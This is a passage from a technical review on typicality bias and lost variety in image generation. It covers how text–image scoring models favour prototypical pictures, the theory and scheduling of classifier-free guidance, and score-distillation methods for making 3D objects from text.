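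There are 18,397 pairs of animals, 12,984 of objects and 14,019 of people. One object pair contrasts a bean bag with a chair. For people, Roy and colleagues combined religion, nationality and sexual orientation with traits such as wealth and intellect. They treated positive traits as typical of groups they classed as privileged, such as Americans, and negative traits as typical of groups they classed as disadvantaged, such as Nigerians. In one example, the prompt describes an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. The correct picture shows a person from a privileged group, and the wrong picture matches the stereotype but gets a detail wrong.

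Six people judged 900 of the pairs, 300 of each kind, and could answer that neither picture was better. The table shows how often the majority of them, and each automatic score, chose the correct picture:

| Evaluator | How it works | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Majority of human judgments | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CLIPScore | Cosine between picture and text | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
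| PickScore | Trained on human preferences between pictures | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | Trained on human preferences between pictures | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| VQAScore | Uses a model that answers questions about pictures | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Rates each picture from 1 to 4 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

All five automatic scores did much worse than people, but this alone does not show that they favour typical pictures.

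### Typicality or missed details

A score could also fail this test because it isn't sensitive to the condition that the wrong picture breaks. A score that doesn't distinguish one branch from two, or left from right, and doesn't favor typical pictures either, would rank the correct picture higher about half the time. For 300 pairs, chance would usually produce an accuracy between 0.44 and 0.56.

CLIPScore and PickScore fall far below this range. For 75% of the animal pairs, CLIPScore rated the wrong picture at least as high as the correct one. Failing to detect the condition can't explain that result, so something about the typical pictures must have raised their scores.

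Differences in image quality are unlikely to explain the scores. Roy and colleagues measured quality with two automatic methods and found almost no difference between the correct and incorrect pictures (averages of 76.34 and 76.21 on one method). Some other feature of penguin pictures could lower their scores, since the penguin is always the untypical animal in its pairs. The pairs with people provide a better check, because the same group can be typical for one trait and untypical for another. A general preference for pictures of Americans, for example, would raise accuracy on some prompts and lower it on others. CLIPScore's accuracy of 0.28 on these pairs therefore suggests that the errors come from associations between groups and traits.

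CLIP probably misses many of the conditions as well. Castro and colleagues tested it on captions that each came with two similar pictures, only one of which matched. CLIP scored the matching picture higher for 87% of the pairs that differed in the subject and 89% of those that differed in the object, but only 81% of those that differed in the verb. They say CLIP behaves like a "bag of words" model, which registers the words in a caption but not how they fit together, and cite other research in which similar models had trouble with counting and spatial relations. When a model can't detect the difference in the number of branches, even a small advantage for the cat can decide the comparison.

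The results near 0.5 are harder to interpret. Suppose a score detects the broken condition in a third of the pairs, and in the rest gives the typical picture the higher score three times out of four. Its accuracy would be:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 0.5

A score that never detects the condition and has no preference for typical pictures would get the same result. ImageReward and VQAScore could fit either description on animals and people. ImageReward's 0.62 on objects is above the range expected by chance, so it must have detected some of the wrong details there.

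GPT-5's results are also harder to interpret because ProtoBias counts a tie as a failure. GPT-5 rates each picture separately on a four-point scale. If it misses an extra branch, it may give both pictures a 4, which counts as a failure even though it has not favoured the cat. GPT-5 was also instructed not to reward a picture for being typical, but without the number of ties, its accuracy of 0.51 to 0.56 is weak evidence of whether it followed that instruction.

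ProtoBias lacks two comparisons that would separate the explanations. Comparing a correct picture of a robin with a correct picture of a penguin would measure only the preference for typical pictures. Comparing a correct picture of a robin with an incorrect one would show whether the score detects the condition.

### Training a score to avoid the error

Roy and colleagues also trained their own score, ProtoScore, on 12,000 ProtoBias examples that they kept separate from the test pairs. They started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that processes both pictures and text, and trained it to score the correct picture in each pair higher. Its accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.95 on animals, from 0.38 to 0.91 on people and from 0.32 to 0.98 on objects.

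However, ProtoScore agreed only weakly with human judges. Roy and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. ProtoScore's kappa was 0.18 on animals, 0.23 on people and 0.18 on objects, whereas human judges had an average kappa of 0.65 to 0.71 with one another. On objects, GPT-5 had a higher kappa (0.27) than ProtoScore, although it was much less accurate.

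These values are low partly because of how kappa works. On animals, people chose the correct picture 91% of the time and ProtoScore 95% of the time, so they would agree on about 87% of the pairs even if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 0.18 means that they agreed on about 89%. On objects, the two accuracies, 82% and 98%, are so far apart that kappa could not have been much above 0.2.

For objects, ProtoScore chose the intended picture in many pairs where most people did not. It may have detected details that people missed, but it could also have learned a shortcut, because the correct picture in every training pair shows the untypical example. A model that learned to rate penguins above robins for the word "bird" would do very well on ProtoBias without checking details such as the number of branches. Roy and colleagues kept versions of the same scene from appearing in both the training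 and test sets, but the same contrasts between animals or objects can appear in both.

Results on other tests suggest that ProtoScore can do more than this. Winoground tests whether a model can match two captions with two pictures when the captions use the same words in a different order. ProtoScore matched both pairs correctly in 64% of the examples, compared with 46% for VQAScore and 8% for CLIPScore. Roy and colleagues do not give a Winoground result for Qwen3-VL-4B before the extra training, so the model may already have had some or all of this ability. On TIFA160, which compares scores with human ratings of generated pictures, ProtoScore's accuracy was 68%, below VQAScore's 71%. A direct test for the shortcut would use prompts for which the robin is correct and the penguin breaks the condition.

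## Guidance: pushing a diffusion model toward the prompt

Guidance pushes the unfinished picture further toward the prompt at each step in which a diffusion model removes noise, whereas text–image scores rate finished pictures. Guidance usually makes pictures clearer and closer to the prompt, but also more alike.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the version of guidance that most text-to-image diffusion models now use. It needs only the diffusion model, whereas an earlier method steered the model with a separate image classifier that developers had to train on noisy pictures.

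### Two predictions at every step

Classifier-free guidance needs a network that can estimate noise both with a caption and without one, so developers leave the caption blank for a random share of the training pictures. Ho and Salimans, who used category names instead of captions, found that leaving out 10% or 20% of the names worked about equally well and that leaving out 50% worked worse.

To make a picture, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with a blank. It then starts from the blank estimate, moves toward the prompted one and continues past it:

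guided estimate = blank estimate + γ × (prompted estimate − blank estimate)

The factor γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1, the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the noise estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At γ = 3, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.5. Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, instead use w = γ − 1 for the strength.

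### The tilted density

Apart from its sign and scale, an ideal noise estimate is the gradient of the noisy picture's log probability, which is the direction in which that log probability rises fastest. Extrapolating between two noise estimates therefore means extrapolating between two gradients:

γ ∇log p(x|t) + (1 − γ) ∇log p(x) = ∇log [p(x|t)^γ p(x)^(1−γ)]

Here p(x) is the probability of picture x when the model has no prompt. The expression in square brackets, rescaled to add up to 1, is the tilted density. People often say that guidance samples from it.

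In the cookie example, the model draws round, star-shaped and square cookies with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for the prompt "a cookie". Suppose that without a prompt it would draw the same three pictures with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. At γ = 3, the tilted density gives the round cookie a weight of 0.7³ / 0.4², or about 2.144. The star gets 0.089 and the square 0.011. Dividing each weight by their total gives the shares in the last column:

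| Shape | With the prompt | Without a prompt | Ratio | Tilted density, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 95.5% |
| Star | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 4.0% |
| Square | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.5% |

This looks like sharpening, which raised the round cookie's share to 97.4% when the power was 3. The tilted density depends on how common a picture is given the prompt, but also on the ratio p(x|t) / p(x). If the shares without a prompt were 80%, 10% and 10%, the star would have the highest ratio, so its share would rise from 20% to 56% and the round cookie's would fall to 37%. But for a fixed prompt, the ratio is proportional to p(t|x), which tends to be higher for the prototype.

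### Why guidance samples something else

The gradient equation is correct at each noise level, but the finished pictures don't necessarily have the tilted density. To sample a distribution, a diffusion model needs the gradients of noisy versions of that distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) explain in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guidance uses different gradients, because tilting two noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to the tilted distribution.

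In one example, each "picture" is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance is 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. At γ = 3, the tilted density has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives variances of 2 and 3, and tilting those distributions gives a variance of only 1.2. Guidance follows this narrower curve, so at this noise level it pulls samples toward the centre too strongly.

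Bradley and Nakkiran calculated the exact variance of the finished samples for two standard samplers. DDPM adds some fresh noise at every step, while DDIM is deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the output. The two produce the same distribution without guidance, but not with it:

| γ | Tilted density, 2/(γ+1) | DDPM, (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) | DDIM, 2^(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
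| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

They also showed that when the steps are very small, a guided DDPM step combines an ordinary denoising step for the prompt with a small random step toward a tilted density of strength 2γ − 1. At γ = 3, that strength is 5. But the sampler takes only one of these small random steps at each noise level, so the samples never settle into the tilted density.

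For deterministic samplers, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact correction. The finished pictures follow, after rescaling:

tilted density × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) D(x))

D(x) adds up the squared difference between the prompted and blank gradients along the path to picture x, with weights that depend on the sampler's noise settings. A picture is rarer than the tilted density implies if the two gradients differ strongly along its path. In the bell-curve example, the difference grows with distance from the centre, which is why DDIM's output is so narrow.

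### One cluster for each prompt

Nobody can calculate D(x) by hand for real pictures, so researchers study Gaussian mixtures, in which the samples form several bell-shaped clusters. In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that each prompt corresponds to one cluster and that the distribution without a prompt is all the clusters combined. They measure confidence, the probability that a sample at a given position belongs to the requested cluster.

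Wu and colleagues prove that if a guided and an unguided sample start from the same noise, the guided one has at least as much confidence throughout sampling, and its confidence approaches 1 as guidance strength grows. This holds for both DDIM and DDPM, but if there are more than two clusters, their centres must lie in nearly perpendicular directions from some common point. For DDIM but not DDPM, they also prove that guidance does not increase differential entropy, a measure of how widely a continuous distribution spreads.

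Very strong guidance can push samples away from the requested target. Wu and colleagues placed three clusters in a line and requested the middle one. At moderate strength, the samples gathered near the centre. At very high strength, each step overshot the centre, and the middle cluster split into two groups that moved toward the outer clusters. Larger steps caused the split at lower strengths, and it would not happen with infinitely small steps.

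This analysis gives each prompt only one cluster, so it can explain why guided pictures of round cookies look more alike, but not why star-shaped cookies disappear.

### Several clusters for each prompt

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, use the reverse arrangement, in which the distribution for a prompt has several clusters of different sizes and the distribution without a prompt is a single, wider bell curve. They divide sampling into three stages.

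At first there is so much noise that the clusters are indistinguishable, and the best prediction for the prompt is the average of all of them. Suppose 70% of cookies are round and lie at position 1, while 30% are stars and lie at −1. The average is 0.4, and the prediction without a prompt is 0. At γ = 3, guidance moves the prediction to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is farther out than the round cookies. The unfinished pictures therefore drift toward the round side before they have a definite shape. With equal numbers of round and star-shaped cookies, the average would be 0, and guidance would not push the pictures toward either shape at this stage.

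In the middle stage the clusters separate. Jin and colleagues prove that, for two clusters and under some further conditions, every path from a certain region leads to the smaller cluster, and that this region does not depend on the guidance strength. Stars are still possible, but the early drift has left few unfinished pictures that can become them.

In the last stage, each picture moves toward the centre of its own cluster, and guidance strengthens this pull. Two pictures of round cookies that start this stage slightly different end up more alike in details such as texture than they would without guidance.

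### The picture grown from zero noise

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, also assume several clusters with the prompt and one without it. They further assume that all of these clusters have the same width and that the prompt's clusters all lie at the same distance from the centre. These restrictions let them derive a formula for the finished samples of a deterministic sampler.

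The first part of the formula magnifies the mixture, moving each cluster γ times as far from the centre and multiplying its variance by γ. Guidance would produce this magnified mixture if the starting noise also had γ times the variance. But the sampler starts with ordinary noise, which is closer to zero, so the second part of the formula gives more weight to samples near the picture that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero.

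In their two-component example, half of the samples for the prompt lie around −3 and half around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without a prompt, the samples lie around 0, also with a standard deviation of 1. At γ = 3, magnification moves the clusters to −9 and 9 and raises their standard deviation to √3, or about 1.73. The weight of a sample at position x is then:

W(x) = √γ exp(−½ (γ − 1) z(x)²)

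To find z(x), one takes the percentile of x in the magnified mixture and looks up the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. The midpoint between the clusters is at the 50th percentile, so z is 0 there and the weight reaches its maximum. Across the right-hand cluster, the weight falls quickly:

| Position | Percentile in the magnified mixture | z | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the midpoint | 50 | 0 | 1.73 |
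| 7.3, one standard deviation inside the cluster's centre | 58 | 0.20 | 1.66 |
| 9, the cluster's centre | 75 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 10.7, one standard deviation outside | 92 | 1.41 | 0.24 |

The cluster therefore shifts toward the centre, and its median is about 8.1 instead of 9. It is still much farther from the centre than the original cluster at 3, so the features that distinguish it are exaggerated. Hardly any samples lie at the midpoint despite its high weight, because the magnified mixture has almost no probability there.

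Each cluster also keeps exactly half of the samples in this example, however strong the guidance. If the clusters differ in size, guidance shifts samples toward the larger one, because a noise value of zero leads there. For example, if the right-hand cluster has 70% of the samples without guidance, the general formula gives it about 82% at γ = 3, 95% at γ = 10 and 99% at γ = 20. The tilted density would give it about 93% at γ = 3, so here guidance favours the common kind less than the tilted density does, although it narrowed the single bell curve more.

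Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the concentration has a limit. The weight around the zero-noise picture never falls off faster than a bell curve whose standard deviation is the clusters' original width, so the samples cannot all collapse onto one picture. Rare kinds of picture can still become rarer, because magnification keeps moving the clusters apart as γ grows. In the example with unequal clusters, the smaller one's share approaches zero.

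### Where the analyses agree

| Analysis | Distribution without a prompt | Distribution with the prompt | What guidance reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Several clusters, one for each class | One of those clusters | Overall spread |
| Jin and colleagues | One wide cluster | Several narrower clusters | The share of smaller clusters, then variety within each cluster |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | One cluster | Several clusters of the same width as the first | The share of samples far from the zero-noise picture |

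In all three analyses, guidance moves samples toward or beyond what is characteristic of the prompt. In Jin and colleagues' analysis and Pfrommer and colleagues' formula, it also reduces the share of the rarer kind of picture when there are two clusters of unequal size. Wu and colleagues' model has no rarer kinds of picture, so this effect cannot arise there.

The two papers disagree about variety within a kind. In the two-component example at γ = 3, the middle 68% of the right-hand cluster runs from about 6.7 to 9.4, which is wider than the original range of 2 to 4 but narrower relative to the distance between the clusters. Jin and colleagues find that pictures within a cluster move closer together, but their proof requires the clusters to be narrower than the distribution without a prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues make the two equally wide, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic because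 pictures made without a prompt should vary more. Jin and colleagues' assumption is therefore more plausible for real pictures.

Pfrommer and colleagues defend their single cluster on other grounds. Pictures generated without a prompt look much worse than prompted ones, which suggests that the blank prediction captures only a rough outline of the data. All three analyses also assume that the network has learned its distributions perfectly.

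### Tests on image generators

Wu and colleagues checked their results only on simulated mixtures. Jin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with guidance strengths of 3 and 9, in some runs switching between them after 20% of the steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance at the start or throughout produced mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied layouts and colours. With another prompt, strong early guidance produced pictures in which nearly all the bicycles were side-on. Jin and colleagues based these comparisons on example pictures and did not count results across many prompts.

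To test the last stage, Jin and colleagues started several pictures from the same noise and added small random changes after 20% of the steps. Under constant guidance, the finished pictures for a prompt about a futuristic city had a mean squared difference of 0.0103. When the guidance had the same average strength but was stronger near the end, the difference was 0.0025, and the flying cars were nearly identical. The second schedule also had weaker guidance in the middle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the final steps.

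Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein and ImageNet models they trained themselves, generating 10,000 pictures for each prompt or category at each guidance strength. Strong guidance moved the pictures in the directions the theory predicts and had no net effect in random directions. The clusters also leaned inward, as in the two-component example.

Another of their tests bears more directly on which version of a picture a generator chooses. They tried 54 prompts with two plausible versions, such as an animal facing left or right, and kept the 29 for which both versions appeared often enough without guidance. They needed the zero-noise picture to predict which version would become more common with guidance, but starting from exactly zero gave flat or striped images, so they removed only the coarse structure from ordinary noise. They then generated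 pictures from 512 starting noises per prompt at guidance strengths from 1 to 12.

Pfrommer and colleagues highlight five prompts for which the predicted version became more common as guidance increased, though the other version did not disappear. They selected these five for having the largest increases among prompts that began fairly evenly split between the two versions. The effect can therefore occur in a large image generator, but we can't tell from these five prompts how often it does.

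### Why developers use guidance

Bradley and Nakkiran note that without guidance, text-to-image models often produce incoherent pictures that do not follow the prompt. Ho and Salimans measured the improvement from guidance on ImageNet with two scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is lower when a set of generated pictures is closer to a set of real ones in realism and variety. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier can easily recognise what each picture shows and the set covers many categories.

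| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance brought the generated pictures much closer to the real photographs. With more guidance, individual pictures became easier to recognise, but the set as a whole moved away from the real photographs. The Inception Score is designed to be higher when a classifier labels pictures confidently, so it would rise for the reason Wu and colleagues describe even if the pictures varied less within each category.

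Developers of text-to-image models often choose higher guidance strengths because they care more about following the prompt, even though this reduces variety, as in the Flow-Int tests. Ho and Salimans warned that this loss of variety could do harm in applications where some parts of the data are already underrepresented. The loss can also become permanent. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely train a second network to reproduce guided outputs directly, and that this network inherits any skew.

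### Weaker guidance at some steps

If most of the loss occurs at the beginning and end of sampling, a developer can weaken guidance there and strengthen it in the middle. Like other sampling-time remedies, this requires no retraining. Jin and colleagues tested a schedule that rises steadily to the midpoint and then falls, with the same average strength as constant guidance. They also tested two schedules by other researchers, one that applies guidance only in a middle interval and one that follows the curve of a beta distribution.

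The experiment used 5,000 captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ten sampling steps. Diversity was measured by making 16 pictures for each of 1,000 captions and calculating how far apart the pictures were in the features of a neural network.

| Schedule | Average γ | Diversity (higher is more varied) | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 1.066 | 0.894 | 28.31 |
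| Rising and falling | 3 | 1.092 | 0.859 | 27.90 |
| Constant | 9 | 1.081 | 0.223 | 38.99 |
| Rising and falling | 9 | 1.223 | 0.932 | 30.26 |
| Middle interval only | 9 | 1.160 | 0.723 | 28.41 |
| Beta curve | 9 | 1.242 | 0.790 | 32.18 |

At a strength of 9, all three schedules improved every measure. At a strength of 3, the rising and falling schedule gained little diversity and slightly lowered ImageReward, the score trained on human preferences. With 20 steps at a strength of 9, the diversity gain shrank to 0.030, with diversity rising from 1.201 to 1.231. Much of the benefit in the table therefore comes from fixing the poor results of combining strong guidance with few steps.

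Under constant guidance, measured diversity rose from 1.066 at a strength of 3 to 1.105 at 7, then fell to 1.081 at 9, whereas the theory predicts a steady decline. Colour saturation roughly doubled over the same range, so the measure may count garish colours and other faults as variety.

At an average guidance strength of 7, diversity was higher when the schedule peaked after 20% of the steps (1.221) than after 80% (1.162). This was also surprising, because the early peak should have lowered diversity more if early guidance did most of the damage to variety. The early peak did worse on quality, with an ImageReward of 0.752 compared with 0.896 for the late peak. A peak at 40% gave the best results on both measures.

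Jiang and Ma reached a similar schedule from their correction formula. In the noise schedule they analyse, the rate at which noise enters varies about a hundredfold, so constant guidance has by far the most influence at the noisiest steps. Their guidance schedule compensates for this and reduces guidance near the end, where errors in the network's estimates matter more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, it balanced variety and quality better than constant guidance and reduced oversaturated colours at high guidance strengths.

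None of these schedules is designed to produce particular shares of each kind of image. A schedule may bring back some of the star-shaped cookies that constant guidance removed, but neither Jin and colleagues nor Jiang and Ma aimed to restore the 20% share that the model had learned.

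## Making 3D objects from text by score distillation

Score distillation sampling (SDS) uses a diffusion model to adjust a single 3D object until it fits the prompt. Repeated runs with the same prompt often produce nearly the same object.

Poole and colleagues introduced SDS in 2022 with a system called DreamFusion. Captioned pictures are far more plentiful than 3D models, so SDS relies on an image generator and needs no 3D training data. The program starts with a rough object, usually a neural network that stores the colour and density at each point in space, and repeats five steps:

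1. Render a picture of the object from a random camera angle.
2. Add random noise to the picture.
3. Have the image model estimate the noise, given the prompt and strong guidance.
4. Subtract the noise that the program actually added from this estimate.
5. Adjust the object so that the picture moves in the opposite direction to the difference.

In symbols, for an object with parameters θ:

change in θ ∝ −(estimated noise − added noise) × ∂(picture)/∂θ

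The difference shows what the image model would remove from the view to make it more likely given the prompt. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 65,000 steps per object, in three stages.

### Why the search settles on one answer

SDS minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the distribution of generated pictures and p is the image model's distribution for the prompt, it equals:

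D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = −Σ q(x) log p(x) − H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when the generated pictures are more spread out. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical. "Reverse" means the average is taken over the generated pictures rather than the image model's.

Suppose pictures of cookies lie along a line, with 70% of them round and centred on −3, and 30% star-shaped and centred on 3. Each group has a standard deviation of 1. A single generated cookie, blurred by noise, is a bell curve of the same width. The reverse KL divergence is 0.36 if this curve is centred on the round peak, 1.20 on the star peak and 2.76 halfway between them. The best position is therefore the round peak, although a search that starts near the star peak could get stuck at it. But SDS also uses high noise levels, at which the peaks merge and a cookie on the star side is pulled toward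 the round ones.

Minimizing forward KL, which averages over the image model's pictures, would put the curve at their mean of −1.2, where there are hardly any cookies. One cookie can't represent both shapes, wherever the curve is placed.

A batch of cookies could represent both, and here the entropy term matters. Counting only the shapes, the two parts of the formula are:

| Batch | −Σ q log p | Entropy | Reverse KL |
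|---|---|---|---|
| All round | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| All stars | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 70% round, 30% stars | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

The mixed batch is best with the entropy term, and the all-round batch is best without it. SDS makes one object at a time, and each camera position gives one picture of that object, plus noise of a set strength. Wang and colleagues show that the entropy is therefore constant, so SDS only maximises the likelihood of each view.

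Strong guidance changes which answer is most likely. In *Dive3D*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) write the guided loss as a difference between two KL divergences, one with the prompt and one without. Since the entropy is constant, minimising this difference means looking for the peak of the density tilted by guidance. Wang and colleagues ran SDS at a guidance strength of 100, where the ratio p(x|t) / p(x) almost entirely determines that peak.

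### A face on every side

A cat made by SDS may have a second face on the back of its head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. Image models draw cats from the front more often than from behind, so they rate almost any view of the head as more likely if it shows a face. SDS improves each view separately, and its objective does not penalise a front view that appears twice.

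Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect without a 3D object by optimising one large picture through small random windows, using the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse in space". SDS filled the picture with duplicate subjects because it pushed each window separately toward a likely picture for the whole prompt.

Extra faces and repeated objects are separate problems. MVDream, an image model trained to draw several views of an object together, rarely produces extra faces. But Yan, Wu and Ma (2024) found in *Flow Score Distillation for Diverse Text-to-3D Generation* that SDS with MVDream made almost identical objects from different random seeds.

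### Restoring the entropy term

Variational score distillation (VSD), introduced in 2023 with ProlificDreamer, can optimise several objects together. It trains a second diffusion model on their renders and uses that model's noise estimate in place of the added noise. With several objects, the entropy is no longer constant, so the objective can reward differences between them. But the compute needed for training can grow in proportion to the number of objects. Wang and colleagues also prove that VSD with a single object has the same objective as SDS.

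Their own method, Entropic Score Distillation (ESD), adds the entropy of all the views of an object taken together:

loss = average of −log p(view | prompt) − λ × entropy across views

The entropy is lower when every side shows the same face than when the front, side and back differ. In practice, ESD trains VSD's second model both with and without the camera position and blends the two estimates using a weight, λ. The extra faces return at λ = 0, where ESD is the same as VSD, and disappear at λ = 1, though some texture detail is lost too. Wang and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.5 worked best.

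They tested the methods on 120 prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three attempts gave a correct object without faults such as a third ear. A classifier also labelled the views, and its uncertainty about single views provides a check on the apparent variety across them:

| Method | Success | FID (lower is better) | Label entropy, single views | Label entropy, all views pooled | Relative gain |
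|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDS | 15% | 292 | 4.30 | 4.86 | 0.12 |
| VSD, one object | 19% | 265 | 3.15 | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| ESD | 56% | 236 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 0.33 |

SDS has the highest pooled entropy, but mainly because the classifier could not identify what its individual views showed. The relative gain allows for this by dividing the increase in entropy from single to pooled views by the single-view entropy, and it favours ESD. None of these measures compares objects from different runs, so a method that made the same well-formed cat every time would score just as well.

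ESD also fails when the image model's bias toward one view is too strong. For "A marble bust of a mouse", most of the image model's pictures show the front, and ESD still put a face on the back.

### Keeping the noise fixed

Yan and colleagues trace the repeated objects to the second step of SDS, which draws fresh noise every time. Different noise makes the image model predict a different clean picture, so the object moves toward one picture after another and ends up as an average of them. They prove that, for flat pictures, the deterministic sampler DDIM makes the same kind of update as SDS, except that the noise stays fixed and its level falls steadily.

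Flow Score Distillation (FSD) applies this to 3D by giving each object its own noise. It lays the noise out like a world map and takes a patch that depends on the camera's direction, so nearby views get similar noise. Using the same noise pattern for every camera left holes in the surfaces.

To measure variety, Yan and colleagues made four objects for each of 16 prompts and calculated the FID between the renders of two objects and those of the other two. Here a higher FID means more variety:

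| Image model | Method | FID between runs | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | SDS | 106.5 | 32.57 |
| Stable Diffusion | FSD | 141.8 | 32.72 |
| MVDream | SDS | 86.6 | 30.93 |
| MVDream | FSD | 174.8 | 30.12 |

FSD needed no extra training steps and used the same guidance strength as SDS. Its CLIP score with MVDream was slightly lower, but CLIP tends to give typical examples higher scores, so more varied objects could score lower without being worse. Faults that differ between runs would also raise the FID. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the objects still vary less than pictures from DDIM, and FSD does not solve the Janus problem when used with Stable Diffusion.

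A related method has been through a broader comparison. Xu, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Score Distillation*, give each object a starting noise and run the image sampler from it to the current noise level. They then use the sampler's noise estimate to update the object, so that each run follows its own path. For 15 prompts, they compared renders of different objects from the same camera using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look:

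| Method | Noise | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS | Fresh at every step | 270.8 | 0.270 |
| SDI | Worked out from the current object | 248.0 | 0.241 |
| Consistent3D | Fixed | 270.6 | 0.294 |
| VSD, several objects | Fresh at every step | 269.2 | 0.334 |
| Diverse Score Distillation | From a sampler with a fixed start | 251.4 | 0.401 |

More variety did not require worse quality in this comparison. SDI had the best FID and the least variety, while Diverse Score Distillation came close to it in quality and had the most variety. When Xu and colleagues changed only the source of the noise in their method, fresh noise gave an LPIPS of 0.333 and an FID of 265.8, both worse than the full method. Like FSD, the full method still produced extra faces with Stable Diffusion, and switching to MVDream removed them.

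### Changing the divergence

Do and Hua (2025), in *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation*, blame reverse KL itself. They propose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed log 2, which should make the optimisation more stable. But minimising it still favours the common kind. In the two-peak example, the divergence is about 0.12 for a single cookie at the round peak and 0.34 for one at the star peak.

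Do and Hua's program only approximates this divergence, and the approximation also changes the noise. The program runs a deterministic sampler backward from the render to get a noisy picture. It then predicts a clean picture from the noisy one, adds fresh noise to make a second noisy picture, and updates the object using the difference between the two noise estimates. Any gain in variety could come from this procedure rather than from the divergence.

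Their measurements also leave the gain in variety uncertain. They compared variety only with DiverseDream, an earlier method that uses reference images. Pooled label entropy was much higher for the new method (5.68 against 2.63), but the objects' image features were slightly more alike (a cosine similarity of 0.668 against 0.644). As with SDS, an unsure classifier also raises the entropy. The evidence on quality is stronger. On single-object prompts from T3Bench, a test set for text-to-3D systems, the method averaged 56.2 for quality and fit to the prompt, compared with 24.4 for DreamFusion and 49.4 for VSD. It took 70 minutes per object, compared with 30 for DreamFusion and 240 for VSD.

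Dive3D replaces KL with a divergence that compares the gradients of the two log probabilities. This matters in the two-peak example because the gradient near the star peak is almost the same as it would be without round cookies. The divergence is therefore close to zero at both peaks, so a run that starts near the stars tends to stay there, at least at low noise levels.

Bai and colleagues support their claim about variety with pictures and give no diversity score. For "a realistic Japanese building", the KL-based method repeatedly produced red and blue towers among green trees on sunny days. Dive3D also produced pavilions and houses, some at night or in snow. These were 2D images, but the 3D examples, such as a pirate ship in the sky, show a similar contrast.

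In GPTEval3D, a benchmark in which a language model compares 3D objects, Dive3D was rated 1243 overall, compared with 1193 for the next best method and 1000 for DreamFusion. But Dive3D also used PickScore as a reward here, so its rating does not measure the effect of the new divergence alone. Dive3D took about an hour per benchmark object on an A100 graphics processor, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that newer systems that reconstruct an object directly from a few generated views are faster.

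### Which explanations fit together

The entropy and noise explanations are compatible. Wang and colleagues' proof that SDS only maximises likelihood depends on fresh noise, which cancels out when averaged over many independent draws. If the program keeps the noise fixed, the noise no longer cancels out, and different runs can reach different objects. A developer could also reasonably try ESD and FSD together, because ESD makes the views of one object differ, while FSD makes separate objects differ.

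Reverse KL is only part of the explanation. It is zero for the mixed batch of cookies, so it favours a single peak only when the generated distribution is too narrow to cover both peaks. FSD and Diverse Score Distillation increased variety without a new divergence. The gradient-based divergence in Dive3D may still help, but its effect needs to be tested without the reward.

None of the five papers compares ESD, FSD, Jensen–Shannon distillation and Dive3D, and differences in guidance make their results hard to combine. Do and Hua used a guidance strength of 13.5, and Bai and colleagues used 7.5 for mesh objects, both far below the 100 that Wang and colleagues used for SDS. Weaker guidance alone could explain some of the added variety. The evidence for fixing the noise is the most direct, because Yan and colleagues kept guidance the same and Xu and colleagues tested the source of the noise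 separately.

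## Fine-tuning image generators on a reward

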